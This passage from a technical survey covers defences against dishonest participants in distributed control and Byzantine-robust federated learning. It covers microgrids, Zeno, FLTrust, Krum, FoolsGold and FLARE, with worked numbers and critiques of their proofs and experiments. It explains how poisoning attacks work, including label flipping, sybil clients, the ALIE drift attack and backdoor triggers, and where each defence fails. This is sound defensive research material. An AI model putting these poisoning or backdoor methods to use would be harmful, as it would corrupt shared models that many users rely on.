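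A controller can agree to a plan and then break it. *Resilient Distributed Energy Management for Systems of Interconnected Microgrids* (Ananduta, Maestre and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in microgrids, which are local electricity networks with their own generators, batteries and consumers. A dishonest microgrid may generate less than it promised, or store more, and draw the difference from its neighbours, which have to cover it at once to keep their power in balance. The paper therefore has each honest microgrid plan with enough battery reserve to survive such an attack.

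The microgrid then tries to identify the attacker with Bayes' theorem. It starts with an estimate of how likely an attack is and assumes that at most one of its neighbours is dishonest. With two neighbours, A and B, there are three hypotheses: no attacker, A is the attacker, or B is. After each observation, the probability of each hypothesis H becomes

P(H | observation) = P(observation | H)·P(H) / Σ P(observation | H′)·P(H′),

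where the sum runs over all three hypotheses.

As a simplified example, suppose an attacker draws extra power in half the steps when it is connected, and the microgrid notices this only as an unexpected drain on its battery. Forecast errors have a known maximum, so a drain above that maximum proves that an attack took place.

| Step | Connected to | Battery drain | No attacker | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
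| Start | – | – | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | A and B | Normal | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | A and B | Excessive | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A only | Normal | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | A only | Normal | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | A only | Normal | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

While the microgrid is connected to both neighbours, it can't tell from the battery drain which of them is responsible. Ananduta and colleagues therefore have each microgrid test its neighbours by choosing which ones to connect to at each step. In the example, each normal step with only A connected halves the odds that A is the attacker, so after five such steps the microgrid is 95% certain that the attacker is B. It could get proof sooner by connecting only to B, but it would have to suffer another attack.

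How quickly the controller becomes certain about a neighbour depends on the assumed attack rate. If the attacker draws extra power in only one step out of ten, reaching the same certainty takes 28 normal steps.

A microgrid that has identified the attacker disconnects from it. Ananduta and colleagues assume that every microgrid can meet its own demand alone, so disconnecting raises costs but doesn't cause a blackout. Excluding a robot from a consensus network can do more harm, as in the case of Zeng's robot 4.

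### Too many scenarios to list

Braun, Albrecht and Lucia (2022), in *Resilient Control of Interconnected Microgrids Under Attack by Robust Nonlinear MPC*, object that the Bayesian test, which Ananduta and colleagues published in a journal version in 2020, has to list every possible attack scenario. This problem grows with the assumed number of attackers. With ten neighbours, the test needs 11 hypotheses if at most one is an attacker, 176 if up to three are, and 1,024 if any number may be. Assuming at most one attacker keeps the test manageable, but two dishonest neighbours would violate that assumption.

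Braun and colleagues avoid the list by searching for the smallest attack that explains the measurements. Each microgrid looks for changes aᵢ to its own control inputs that solve

minimise ‖aᵢ‖₁, subject to ‖measured output − output predicted with aᵢ‖₂ ≤ εᵢ.

The quantity ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. Minimising it tends to make most of the changes zero, which fits the expectation that an attacker controls only a few components. This method finds tampering inside a microgrid, such as a hijacked generator, so it doesn't directly replace a test of the neighbours' honesty.

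The tolerance εᵢ is hard to choose because changes in the neighbours' power flows between measurements aren't known in advance. Braun and colleagues use a fixed value. A follow-up, *Resilient Model Predictive Control of Distributed Systems Under Attack* (2023), applies the local search to three microgrids, each connected to the other two and to the main grid.

The problem of having many scenarios partly returns when the controller plans its response. Braun and colleagues represent each attacked component by three values: the average of the attacks identified so far and the values one standard deviation above and below it. The controller plans for every combination of these values, so five attacked components produce 3⁵ = 243 scenarios.

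Nogueira, Bourdais and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation-Maximization Based Defense Mechanism for Distributed Model Predictive Control*, try to correct false messages without excluding their sender. In their system, a coordinator divides a limited resource, such as heating power for several rooms. Each room's controller replies with a number λ for its dissatisfaction with its share θ. In a simple case, an honest reply might be λ = 10 − 2θ. The 10 changes with the room's needs, but the slope of −2 stays the same. If an attacker triples every reply, the coordinator receives 30 − 6θ. It can infer the tripling from the slope of −6 and divide the replies by three.

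The slope also depends on which limits are active, for example whether a heater is already switched off. With t such limits, there can be up to 2ᵗ different slopes, and the coordinator cannot observe which one applies to a given reply. Expectation-maximisation estimates how likely each reply is to belong to each slope, recalculates the slopes using those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This handles the many combinations of limits, but not the problem of listing every possible group of attackers.

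### Other ways to turn a comparison into trust

A single residual can mislead when measurements are noisy. *Resilient synchronization of distributed multi-agent systems under attacks* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means m apart, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5, and a shift of three gives 4.5.

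Each agent uses the divergence to form a self-belief, a measure of how much it can trust the information it receives, and sends this to its neighbours. If its self-belief is low, it also calculates a trust value for each neighbour. The aim is to reject a neighbour only if it is compromised, not just because its values differ after a legitimate change. Self-belief is most useful when an honest agent receives bad data and warns the others. A hijacked agent could report a high self-belief, so its neighbours still need their own trust values.

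RoboTrust makes trust slow to gain and quick to lose. Mikulski, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Trust Method for Multi-Agent Consensus*, developed it for military robots because a single forgetting factor makes trust rise and fall at the same rate. An acceptance function, which the system's designer must supply, marks each observation as 1 (acceptable) or 0. RoboTrust then calculates the share of acceptable observations over several recent periods and uses the lowest:

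T = min over n from τ + 1 to c + 1 of (acceptable observations among the last n)/n.

Here τ sets the tolerance for bad observations and c sets how much confirmation full trust requires. With τ = 1 and c = 4, the periods cover the last two to five observations. A robot with a perfect record drops from 1 to 0.5 after one bad observation and to 0 after two. Five good observations in a row then raise its score to 0.33, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1. Mikulski and colleagues prefer to start new robots at 0, whereas the Beta score starts them at 0.5.

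The proof that agents using trust scores as weights reach consensus assumes a fixed network in which every agent can reach every other, and it uses the same weights at every step. But RoboTrust's scores change over time, and a score of 0 removes a link, which can leave some agents unable to reach others.

Gil and colleagues list coverage control, in which robots spread out to monitor an area, among the uses of cooperating machines. A score for sensor health can determine how much of the area each robot monitors. One way is to assign each point to the robot with the smallest value of (distance)² − w, where w is the robot's health weight. If two robots are 10 metres apart and have equal weights, the boundary is halfway between them. If one robot's sensor deteriorates and its weight falls by 40, the boundary moves to 3 metres from it, and the healthy robot covers the remaining 7. This works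 for faulty sensors, but a malicious robot could ignore the new boundary or claim to be healthy.

### Lies that fit the model

All these comparisons can make honest agents look guilty if the model is inaccurate. Braun and colleagues note that the usual linear battery model is a poor approximation when a battery is nearly full or empty, and attacks push batteries to those extremes. An honest microgrid could then show a large residual just when others are looking for an attacker. Jia, Wang and colleagues, in *Reputation-based Distributed Filtering Over Sensor Networks*, apply reputation to sensors that monitor a randomly varying nonlinear system over a network that rounds their data, so even a perfect sensor's reports will differ slightly from a perfect prediction.

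Widening the threshold protects honest agents from being flagged but lets malicious ones report larger errors. Suppose the five robots agree on a heading and the threshold is 1 degree. A malicious robot can report 1 degree more than predicted in every round without failing a check. The average moves by 0.2 degrees each time, so after 100 rounds the group is 20 degrees off course. A shrinking threshold limits this drift. If it starts at 1 degree and falls by 10% per round, the total drift can't exceed 2 degrees. This only works if the honest robots' own errors shrink at least as fast.

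The same problem affects microgrids. Ananduta and colleagues recognise that their method can't detect an attack smaller than the maximum forecast error, because such an attack looks the same as an ordinary change in demand.

A robot can lie about its starting value without producing a residual. If its true heading is 25 degrees, it can report 90 in the first round and then follow the averaging rule perfectly. Zeng's detection phase cannot predict a starting value, so the robot passes every check and all five robots agree on 38 degrees. If someone discovered the lie later, rollback would help only if the group also excluded the robot, because the false 90 would be among the saved values.

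Controllers can misreport their needs during negotiation. Maestre and colleagues describe attackers that report false targets or false limits, or respond to only a fraction of the agreed price. Responding to half the price has the same effect as doubling the attacker's own costs in the negotiation. If the attacker then carries out the negotiated plan exactly, it counts as honest under Ananduta and colleagues' definition. Nogueira and colleagues' method can also miss false reports. If a room's controller replies 14 − 2θ instead of 10 − 2θ, it reports a greater need for heat, but the slope is unchanged, and the room's needs may really have changed.

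Maestre and colleagues therefore try to limit the effect of false information without identifying who sent it. Their controllers plan for several sets of prices from past periods when the information was trustworthy, which makes it harder for a controller that sends false information to manipulate the current negotiation.

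## How can a federated learning server score updates against data it trusts?

A federated learning server that holds some examples of its own can use them to score clients' updates. It can't compute a residual as a controller does, because it never sees the clients' data and so can't predict what an honest client will send. Zeno instead checks whether an update improves the model on the server's examples, and FLTrust checks whether it resembles an update that the server computes from them. Both score each round's updates without keeping a record of the senders, and both can work when most clients are malicious.

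### Zeno: does the update lower the loss?

Training aims to lower a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. In the system that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) describe in *Zeno*, each worker sends the server a gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the server moves the model a short step the opposite way. First, though, the server draws a few examples and gives each gradient u a score:

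score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖².

Here x is the current model, f is the average loss on the server's examples, γ is the step size and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The first two terms estimate how much the update would lower the loss. The last term, weighted by ρ, penalizes large updates because they do more harm if the estimate is wrong. The server then discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. It draws its examples only after the updates arrive, so workers can't tailor their updates to those examples.

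In the earlier example of ten phones, suppose the parameter is at 0, the loss on the server's examples is (x − 1)², γ is 1 and ρ is 0.01. An honest phone's update would move the parameter to 1, lowering the loss from 1 to 0, and scores 0.99. The attacker's update would move it to −59, raising the loss to 3,600, and scores about −3,634. Each score doesn't depend on what the other phones send, so even if nine phones sent −59, the one honest phone would still score highest.

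The server can keep faulty updates, but only if they score well. Suppose q of the m workers are faulty and the server discards at least the q lowest-scoring updates. It then keeps at most m − q updates, the number of honest ones. The best update it keeps scores at least as high as the best honest update, the second best scores at least as high as the second-best honest update, and so on for every update it keeps.

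From this, Xie and colleagues derive a convergence result. After T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of the order of

1/√T + (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)².

A gradient near zero means that training has levelled off, though not necessarily at the best possible model. Only the first term shrinks as training continues. With 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, the second term is 0.125 if the server discards 12 updates and 2.5 if it discards 16, so overestimating the number of faulty workers can make this term much larger.

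The result has several conditions:

- At least one worker is honest, and b is at least q, so the server needs an upper limit on the number of faulty workers.
- The server's examples come from the same distribution as the training data.
- The loss has limited curvature, and honest gradients have limited variance and size.
- The step size is small enough, and ρ is large enough for the shape of the loss.

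If workers hold different kinds of data, the server's examples must represent every kind, and the bound gains an error term of order b/m that more training doesn't remove.

The proof also wrongly treats the updates that the server keeps as independent of the examples it used to choose them. Suppose a model's only parameter is at its best value, 0. Each example is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is half the squared distance to the example, so the average loss is 0.5. There are three workers, and the server tests their updates on one example and keeps only the best. If two faulty workers propose moving to +1 and −1, one of these updates always matches the example. The server accepts that update, and the average loss doubles to 1. The step size and penalty from the paper's experiments don't prevent this. This case contradicts the conclusion Xie and colleagues draw from their theorem,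 that a single example is enough in theory. A larger sample reduces the damage.

The experiments on Zeno used 20 workers to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The faulty workers either trained on wrong labels or sent reversed gradients. When 12 workers were faulty, Zeno was the only method that converged in every experiment, even though the server tested updates on just four examples. However, these faults were not designed to defeat Zeno.

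Several successors also use a trusted sample. *Zeno++* (2019) lets the server process each update as it arrives, even from an anonymous worker, so scoring updates this way avoids the loss of anonymity that comes with keeping records. *ByGARS* (2020) uses the comparison with the server's data to compute a reputation for each worker, and includes a test with one honest worker and seven attackers.

### FLTrust: does the update point the right way?

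FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *FLTrust*, compares directions instead of losses. The server holds a small, clean set of examples called the root dataset. In each round, every client i trains the current model on its own data and sends an update gᵢ, while the server trains the same model on the root dataset to get its own update g₀. The client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between the two, with negative values set to zero:

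TSᵢ = max(0, gᵢ·g₀/(‖gᵢ‖‖g₀‖)).

The cosine is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server then rescales each client's update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

g = Σ TSᵢ·(‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖)·gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5. One client sends an honest update, one sends the reverse of the honest update, and one sends a huge update that changes only the first parameter.

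| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 62% |
| Reversed | (−4, −3) | −0.96 | 0 | (−4, −3) | 0% |
| Oversized | (100, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0) | 38% |

Plain averaging gives (33.3, 0), while FLTrust gives (4.4, 1.8). The oversized update still affects the direction a good deal, but its length no longer matters.

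This example also shows why FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. Unlike a median, it has a fixed reference, the server's own update. Every update with a positive score makes some progress in the server's direction, so their average does too, and a small enough step along that average lowers the loss on the root dataset. The average's progress as a share of the server's own is Σ TSᵢ²/Σ TSᵢ, which is 82% here. If one client in ten matches the server's direction exactly, the other nine can't push this share below 48%, whatever they send.

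But the share can approach zero if no client is honest. The calculation also covers only progress on the root data, and an attacker can use the rest of its update for something else, such as a backdoor. A backdoor makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain trigger, and behave normally otherwise.

### The FLTrust theorem

Cao and colleagues state a theorem that the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible model, w*, is bounded for any number of malicious clients. In slightly simplified notation, the distance after t rounds satisfies, with high probability,

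‖wₜ − w*‖ ≤ cᵗ·‖w₀ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/(1 − c),

where c = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL.

Here α is the step size, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are sampling errors that shrink as the root dataset grows. If c is below 1, the first term fades and only the sampling error remains. The theorem assumes that:

- The expected loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and its curvature is between μ and L. The loss on actual data must also be smooth, with high probability. Neural networks don't generally have such a loss.
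- Random variation in the gradients rarely produces extreme values.
- The root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from the same distribution.
- Each client takes one training step per round, and the parameters stay within a limited region.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem doesn't establish a useful bound, because c is never below 1. The proof sets α = μ/(2L²), which makes the last term of c equal to μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, the first and last terms already add up to 1.099, so the bound grows by about 10% per round. Their sum exceeds 1 for every possible ratio, since μ can't exceed L, and changing the step size doesn't fix this. The proof allows the combined update to differ from the true gradient by more than twice the gradient's length, which is enough to reverse the update's direction.

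No proof could cover the case in which every client is malicious. Suppose they all send updates almost at right angles to the server's. Their scores are tiny but positive, so dividing by the sum of the scores restores the combined update to full length. If the loss is a perfectly round bowl and the step size is the one in the proof, the model's distance from the lowest point grows by about 12% each round, whereas the server's own update would halve it.

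### Error rates under attack

The evidence for FLTrust is therefore mainly experimental. Cao and colleagues tested it on six datasets, with 100 root examples and 20% of clients malicious. Most tests used 100 clients, but those on the phone data used 30 and those on the medical images used 40. The attackers flipped labels, used attacks designed to defeat Krum or trimmed means and medians, or used an adaptive attack designed to defeat FLTrust, in which they knew every client's update and the server's own. The table gives the share of test examples that the model misclassified under the most damaging of these attacks.

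| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, worst attack | Median, worst attack | FLTrust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, spread evenly | 4% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Handwritten digits, spread unevenly | 4% | 28% | 90% | 6% |
| Fashion images | 10% | 90% | 27% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16% | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| Activity data from phones | 3% | 32% | 13% | 5% |
| Medical tissue images | 10% | 64% | 47% | 13% |

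FLTrust's error was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. A separate backdoor attack succeeded at most 3% of the time against FLTrust, but on three of the datasets it succeeded every time against plain averaging.

Tests on the unevenly spread digits show what each part of the method contributes. A model that the server trained on the root dataset alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% when clients took part, so the clients' data were still valuable. Without rescaling, attackers who enlarged their backdoor updates raised the error to 94%. When the server kept negative scores, the error was 28% even with no attack. The adaptive attack raised the error to 94% when the server included its own update in the average with a score of 1.

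Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough, since larger sets helped only slightly. On the digits, existing attacks did little damage even when 90% of clients were malicious. On every dataset, FLTrust's error under the adaptive attack stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack when 40% of clients were malicious, and on some datasets this held at 60%.

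### When the root data are biased

If the server doesn't assume that most clients are honest, it must hold representative data of its own. A small amount can be cheap to collect. Cao and colleagues point out that Google has asked employees to type on its phone keyboard to create such data. But employees may not write like the keyboard's users, so some honest phones could get low scores in every round.

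If the root data are biased enough, the server can give attackers more weight than honest clients. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the bias turns the server's update by 90 degrees, from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The honest client's cosine becomes −0.28, the reversed client's becomes 0.28, and the oversized update's is also negative. The server would then reject the honest client and the oversized update and follow only the reversed client.

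Cao and colleagues measured this effect by drawing a growing share of the root examples from a single class. Each of these datasets has ten classes, so a share of 10% is unbiased. The table shows FLTrust's error under the most damaging of the same attacks.

| Dataset | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spread unevenly | 6% | 7% | 8% | 13% | 90% |
| Fashion images | 14% | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% |
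| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates moderate bias in its root data and then fails abruptly, at a point that depends on the dataset. With an 80% share, the CIFAR-10 model had an error of 90%, the same as random guessing, even without an attack. *XFED* (2026) also found, on a dataset of purchases, that more biased root data lowered accuracy without an attack and made attacks more damaging.

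A server also needs to know how the clients' data are distributed to tell whether its root data are biased. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) say that, for this reason, it is often impractical to assume a server has trusted root data. They add that holding such data may conflict with the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Minghong Fang was also one of FLTrust's two lead authors.

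### Recent tests and replacements

Recent tests of FLTrust have given mixed results. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) studied ten clients that fine-tuned the last layer of an existing model to recognise sketches. The model's developer could draw the root dataset of 1,000 images from clean data it already had from the earlier training. When half the clients trained on images with a backdoor trigger, the backdoor worked 31% of the time under plain averaging and 4% under FLTrust. When all ten did so, it worked 55% of the time under plain averaging and 50% under FLTrust.

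FLTrust never excluded a malicious client completely in these tests. Honest clients had average scores of about 0.4 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29, because most of a malicious client's data were clean and its update mostly pointed in the right direction. When half the clients were malicious, FLTrust cut their combined weight from 50% to 27%. The backdoor's success rate was still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each test only once, their attackers didn't adapt to FLTrust, and the root data matched the test data, all of which limit how far the good results generalise.

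*ATR-Bench* (2025) reports much worse results. With unevenly distributed digits, FLTrust's accuracy was 11.35% in 9 of 12 attacked settings, exactly what a model would get by predicting "1" for every test image. But in three cases, accuracy was 67% to 79% with 40% of clients malicious, far higher than with 20%. This suggests that unstable training or an unsuitable setup caused at least some of the failures.

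In a test by Jia and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 20% of nodes reversing their gradients, FLTrust reached 73.1% accuracy. Their own method, OpenCLAW-Nexus, reached 72.6% using public test examples instead of private root data. The gap is too small to rank the two methods, but the similar results suggest that the trusted data need not be secret or belong to one server. The examples must still be representative, and an attacker can study public ones in advance.

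FLTrust remains a standard point of comparison, while Zeno has become less common. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 17 defences, including FLTrust but not Zeno, against 15 attacks. It lists FLTrust as the only one of the 17 that doesn't rely on an honest majority.

Some newer methods still use trusted data, but in different ways. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) combines a clean dataset with the workers' gradients through semi-verified mean estimation, which estimates an average from a few trusted values and many untrusted ones. *FoggyTrust* (2026) divides 100 clients into groups of ten and calculates trust scores within each group. This helps against attackers who manipulate their updates directly, but not against label flipping on fashion images or CIFAR-10. Updates from clients with flipped labels look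 plausible and agree with one another, and errors matter more in a group of ten than in a pool of 100.

Other methods use no trusted data. FoundationFL, by Fang and colleagues, finds the client update furthest from the extremes, adds copies of it to the pool, and then takes a median or trimmed mean. For the ten phones, whose updates range from −59 to 1.2, it would copy the update of 0.8. The copies make the pool more uniform, which leaves attackers less room to hide among honest clients with unusual data. But without a trusted reference, Fang and colleagues again have to assume that most clients are honest. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) also uses no trusted data. It compares clients with one another and keeps a reputation for each over many rounds.

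## What if the server can only compare clients with one another, round after round?

A server without trusted data can still compare clients' updates within a round and each client's behaviour across rounds. Within a round, some methods flag clients as untrustworthy if their updates differ from the rest, while others flag clients whose updates are too similar.

### Distrusting clients that differ

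Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, measures how far each update is from its nearest neighbours. If there are n clients and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious, client i's score is

score(i) = Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

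In the earlier example of ten phones, with f = 1, each score covers seven neighbours. A phone that sends 1.0 scores 0.08, one that sends 0.8 scores 0.32, and the attacker that sends −59 scores about 25,000. Krum therefore uses 1.0.

Krum can also fail when every client is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a model on handwritten digits, with one digit making up half the examples, another a quarter, and so on. Updates from the same digit resemble each other, so Krum always chose one from the two most common digits, and the model never learned the other eight. They also prove that on some simple problems Krum and the median never reach the best model, even with unlimited honest clients, although plain averaging does. They expect fewer problems in standard image recognition with large batches, where random variation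 roughly follows a bell curve.

*Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes Byzantine-FedVote, which also rewards agreement but takes past rounds into account. Each client rounds every parameter of its model to +1 or −1, and the server takes a majority vote on each one. A client's credibility for the round is the share of its votes that match the majority. The server keeps a moving average of this share, with a factor of 0.5 in the experiments, and weights each client in proportion to its average. A client that agrees with the majority on 80% of parameters therefore ends up with four times the weight of one that agrees on 20%.

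In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell by less than 7% when 15 of the 31 clients reversed their votes, trained on wrong labels or voted at random. One more attacker would have given the attackers a majority, and low credibility wouldn't have stopped them, because the vote that determines credibility counts every client equally. A subtler attacker could vote honestly on 99% of the parameters and lie about the rest, which would lower its credibility by at most 0.01. Yue and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't show how much damage such attacks could do, because it covers only evenly distributed data and the version without credibility weights.

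### Distrusting clients that are too alike

Agreement is poor evidence of honesty if one attacker controls many clients. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, gave each of ten honest clients a different digit, then added fake clients whose 1s were labelled as 7s. With one fake client, the final model mistook 35.9% of 1s for 7s. With two, it mistook 96.2%, because the fake clients outnumbered the only honest client with any 1s. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%, so checking those digits would hardly have revealed the attack.

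A large enough group of fake clients can also defeat Krum. If the server sets f to 3 and six of ten clients send identical updates, each of the six has five identical neighbours and gets the best possible score, 0.

Fung and colleagues' method, FoolsGold, instead penalises this similarity. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds to get a history Hᵢ, and calculates

weight(i) = 1 − max over j ≠ i of cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ).

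Two fake clients with the same goal might have histories with a cosine similarity of 0.98, which gives each a weight of 0.02. An honest client whose closest match has a similarity of 0.3 gets 0.7. FoolsGold then rescales the weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1. It also makes an adjustment to protect honest clients that happen to resemble a fake one. Comparing whole histories helps because random variation can hide the similarity between fake clients in a single round.

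FoolsGold doesn't assume a limit on the number of fake clients, but it can't identify a lone attacker, who resembles no other client. It can also mistake honest clients with similar data for copies of one another. Fung and colleagues therefore assume that honest clients' data differ, and that at least one honest client has examples of each class. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 4,950 with 100 clients to about 50 million with 10,000. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies these comparisons and the memory needed to store the models as limits on FoolsGold's scalability.

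Krum works best when honest clients have similar data and FoolsGold when their data differ, so a server that can't see the data may not know which to use.

### Why memory helps

Suppose 100 phones each propose a value for a parameter in every round, and the best value is the average of what honest phones propose. Consider two possibilities:

- All the phones are honest but noisy. Each has a 10% chance of proposing 5 in any round, and otherwise proposes 0. The best value is 0.5.
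- Eighty honest phones always propose 0, so the best value is 0. The other 20 are malicious and take turns proposing 5, so that the number of 5s varies from round to round just as it would in the first case.

In both cases, the server receives about ten 5s and ninety 0s per round. Only about one round in a thousand would require more than 20 malicious phones to keep up the imitation. A rule that uses only the current values must treat both cases the same way, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them, however many rounds it runs.

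A server that records what each phone sent can tell the two cases apart. After 50 rounds, every phone in the first case has proposed the value 5 about five times. In the second case, each malicious phone has proposed it about 25 times, and the other phones never have.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies to any rule whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' names in each round, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. For some problems with a bowl-shaped loss, such a rule leaves the expected loss above its minimum by at least the order of

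δσ²/μ,

where δ is the share of malicious clients, σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ is the curvature of the loss. The number of rounds that the theorem covers grows exponentially with the number of attackers, from about 55 rounds for 20 attackers to more than a million for 60.

The ALIE ("a little is enough") attack exploits this weakness. The attackers estimate the average and spread of honest updates, then all send an update that is slightly off in the same direction. Each false update is within the normal range, but the errors add up.

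Karimireddy and colleagues address this by having each client send a running average of its updates, known as worker momentum. If the average keeps 90% of its old value each time, the standard deviation of independent random noise falls to 23% of its original size, while a constant bias remains in full. A constant lie of one standard deviation is hard to notice in a single round, but it amounts to more than four standard deviations in the running average. The server can then combine these averages with a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training converges if all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and the malicious clients stay the same throughout.

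This approach uses memory without giving anyone a reputation. Reputation systems have to assume that the group of malicious workers does not change every round, because if it can, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) points out that a long history can count old misbehaviour against a worker that has since become honest. Its method therefore keeps the history short, averaging on the order of log T rounds in a training run of T rounds.

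### FLARE: three kinds of evidence

FLARE, which Younesi and colleagues published in November 2025, gives each client three scores:

- **Consistency:** 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the cosine between the client's latest update and a running average of its own past updates.
- **Anomaly:** 1 if the update's distance from the round's average is at most 2.5, and exp(−0.5(distance − 2.5)) if it is greater. The distance takes into account how much each parameter normally varies.
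- **Reliability:** 0.7 times the share of recent rounds in which the client took part, plus 0.3/(1 + the variance of its response times).

Each score misses some attackers. A client that sends poisoned updates from the start can be consistent with its own past, a slightly falsified update stays below the anomaly threshold, and an attacker with a good connection looks reliable. The published anomaly formula also adds up deviations over all parameters, so for the CIFAR-10 model, with 11.2 million parameters, an honest client's distance would typically be over 3,000. The threshold of 2.5 therefore makes sense only with further scaling.

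A client's reputation is a weighted average of the three scores. FLARE gives more weight to scores that vary widely between clients and separate previously suspicious clients from the rest. In practice, this adjustment is small. Suppose a fifth of clients are malicious, and one score gives them 0 and everyone else 1, while the other two scores are the same for everyone. The formula then raises the useful score's weight only from 33% to 37%. Adjustments for the stage of training and the suspected type of attack can raise it somewhat more.

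The threshold for full trust also changes:

threshold = 0.5 + 0.4·(convergence) − 0.5·(share of suspicious clients).

The server raises its reputation threshold as the model converges, but lowers it when many clients look suspicious, so that it doesn't exclude too many. With a convergence measure of 0.5 and 20% of clients suspicious, the threshold is 0.6. A client with a reputation of 0.6 or more gets full weight, and one with 0.45 gets 0.45/0.6, or 75%. A client below 0.3, half the threshold, gets none. FLARE also shortens any update longer than the median, so an attacker can't make up for a low weight by sending a huge update.

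Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE on three image datasets with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 200 rounds. The six attacks were wrong labels, random noise, enlarged updates, alternating good and bad behaviour, ALIE, and "statistical mimicry". The last, their own design, mixes an honest update with imitation data and a small, constant drift. On CIFAR-10 with random noise, accuracy fell from 92.2% when 5% of clients were malicious to 85.1% when 30% were. Without partial weights, accuracy with 30% malicious clients was 76.7%.

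They compared FLARE with seven other methods, including Krum, trimmed means, FLTrust and another reputation system. On handwritten digits, they report F1 scores about 15–30% higher than the strongest of these. F1 combines the share of malicious clients that a system catches with the share of its accusations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Results for FLARE on all three datasets, with unevenly distributed data, are less consistent:

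| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Wrong labels | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Enlarged updates | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Statistical mimicry | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ALIE | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Younesi and colleagues describe these as detection scores, but some are for runs without an attack, which have no malicious clients to detect. Another table lists nearly the same numbers for ALIE and statistical mimicry as accuracies, so the figures may instead show how well the model classifies images. Either way, FLARE does badly against ALIE on the two harder datasets, even though memory should help most against this kind of attack. The model's loss on CIFAR-10 was also more than twice as high under ALIE as without an attack.

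### Three other multi-round systems

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) measures each update's distance from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. An update scores 1 if this distance is at most 3 and 0 if it is 7 or more, and the score falls linearly in between. A client's reputation is a moving average of its scores, and its weight in the model is its reputation multiplied by its current score. An update at distance 7 or more therefore gets no weight, however high the client's reputation, and a client with a low reputation has little influence even when its latest update looks normal.

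Their main test used ten clients and a simple model that detects attacks in 5G network traffic. With 70% of clients malicious, the full system reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84.8% without reputation and 78.5% when the weights ignored the current φ. But if more than half the clients send the same false update, that update becomes the geometric median, so the result can't hold for every attack by 70% of clients. Sheikhi and colleagues also call their improvements over nine other methods statistically significant, although six of the nine p-values they list are above the usual limit of 0.05.

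In the 1,000-node deployment of OpenCLAW-Nexus, the decentralised system from May 2026, honest nodes reached reputations above 0.85 and unreliable ones fell below 0.40, a gap of more than 0.45. Jia and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the expected gap between honest and malicious nodes' reputations approaches the difference in how often they receive good verdicts. The unreliable nodes sent bad updates 40% of the time, so perfect verdicts would give a gap of 0.4, and verdicts with a 17% error rate would give about 0.26. The reported gap is larger than both, and the paper doesn't explain why.

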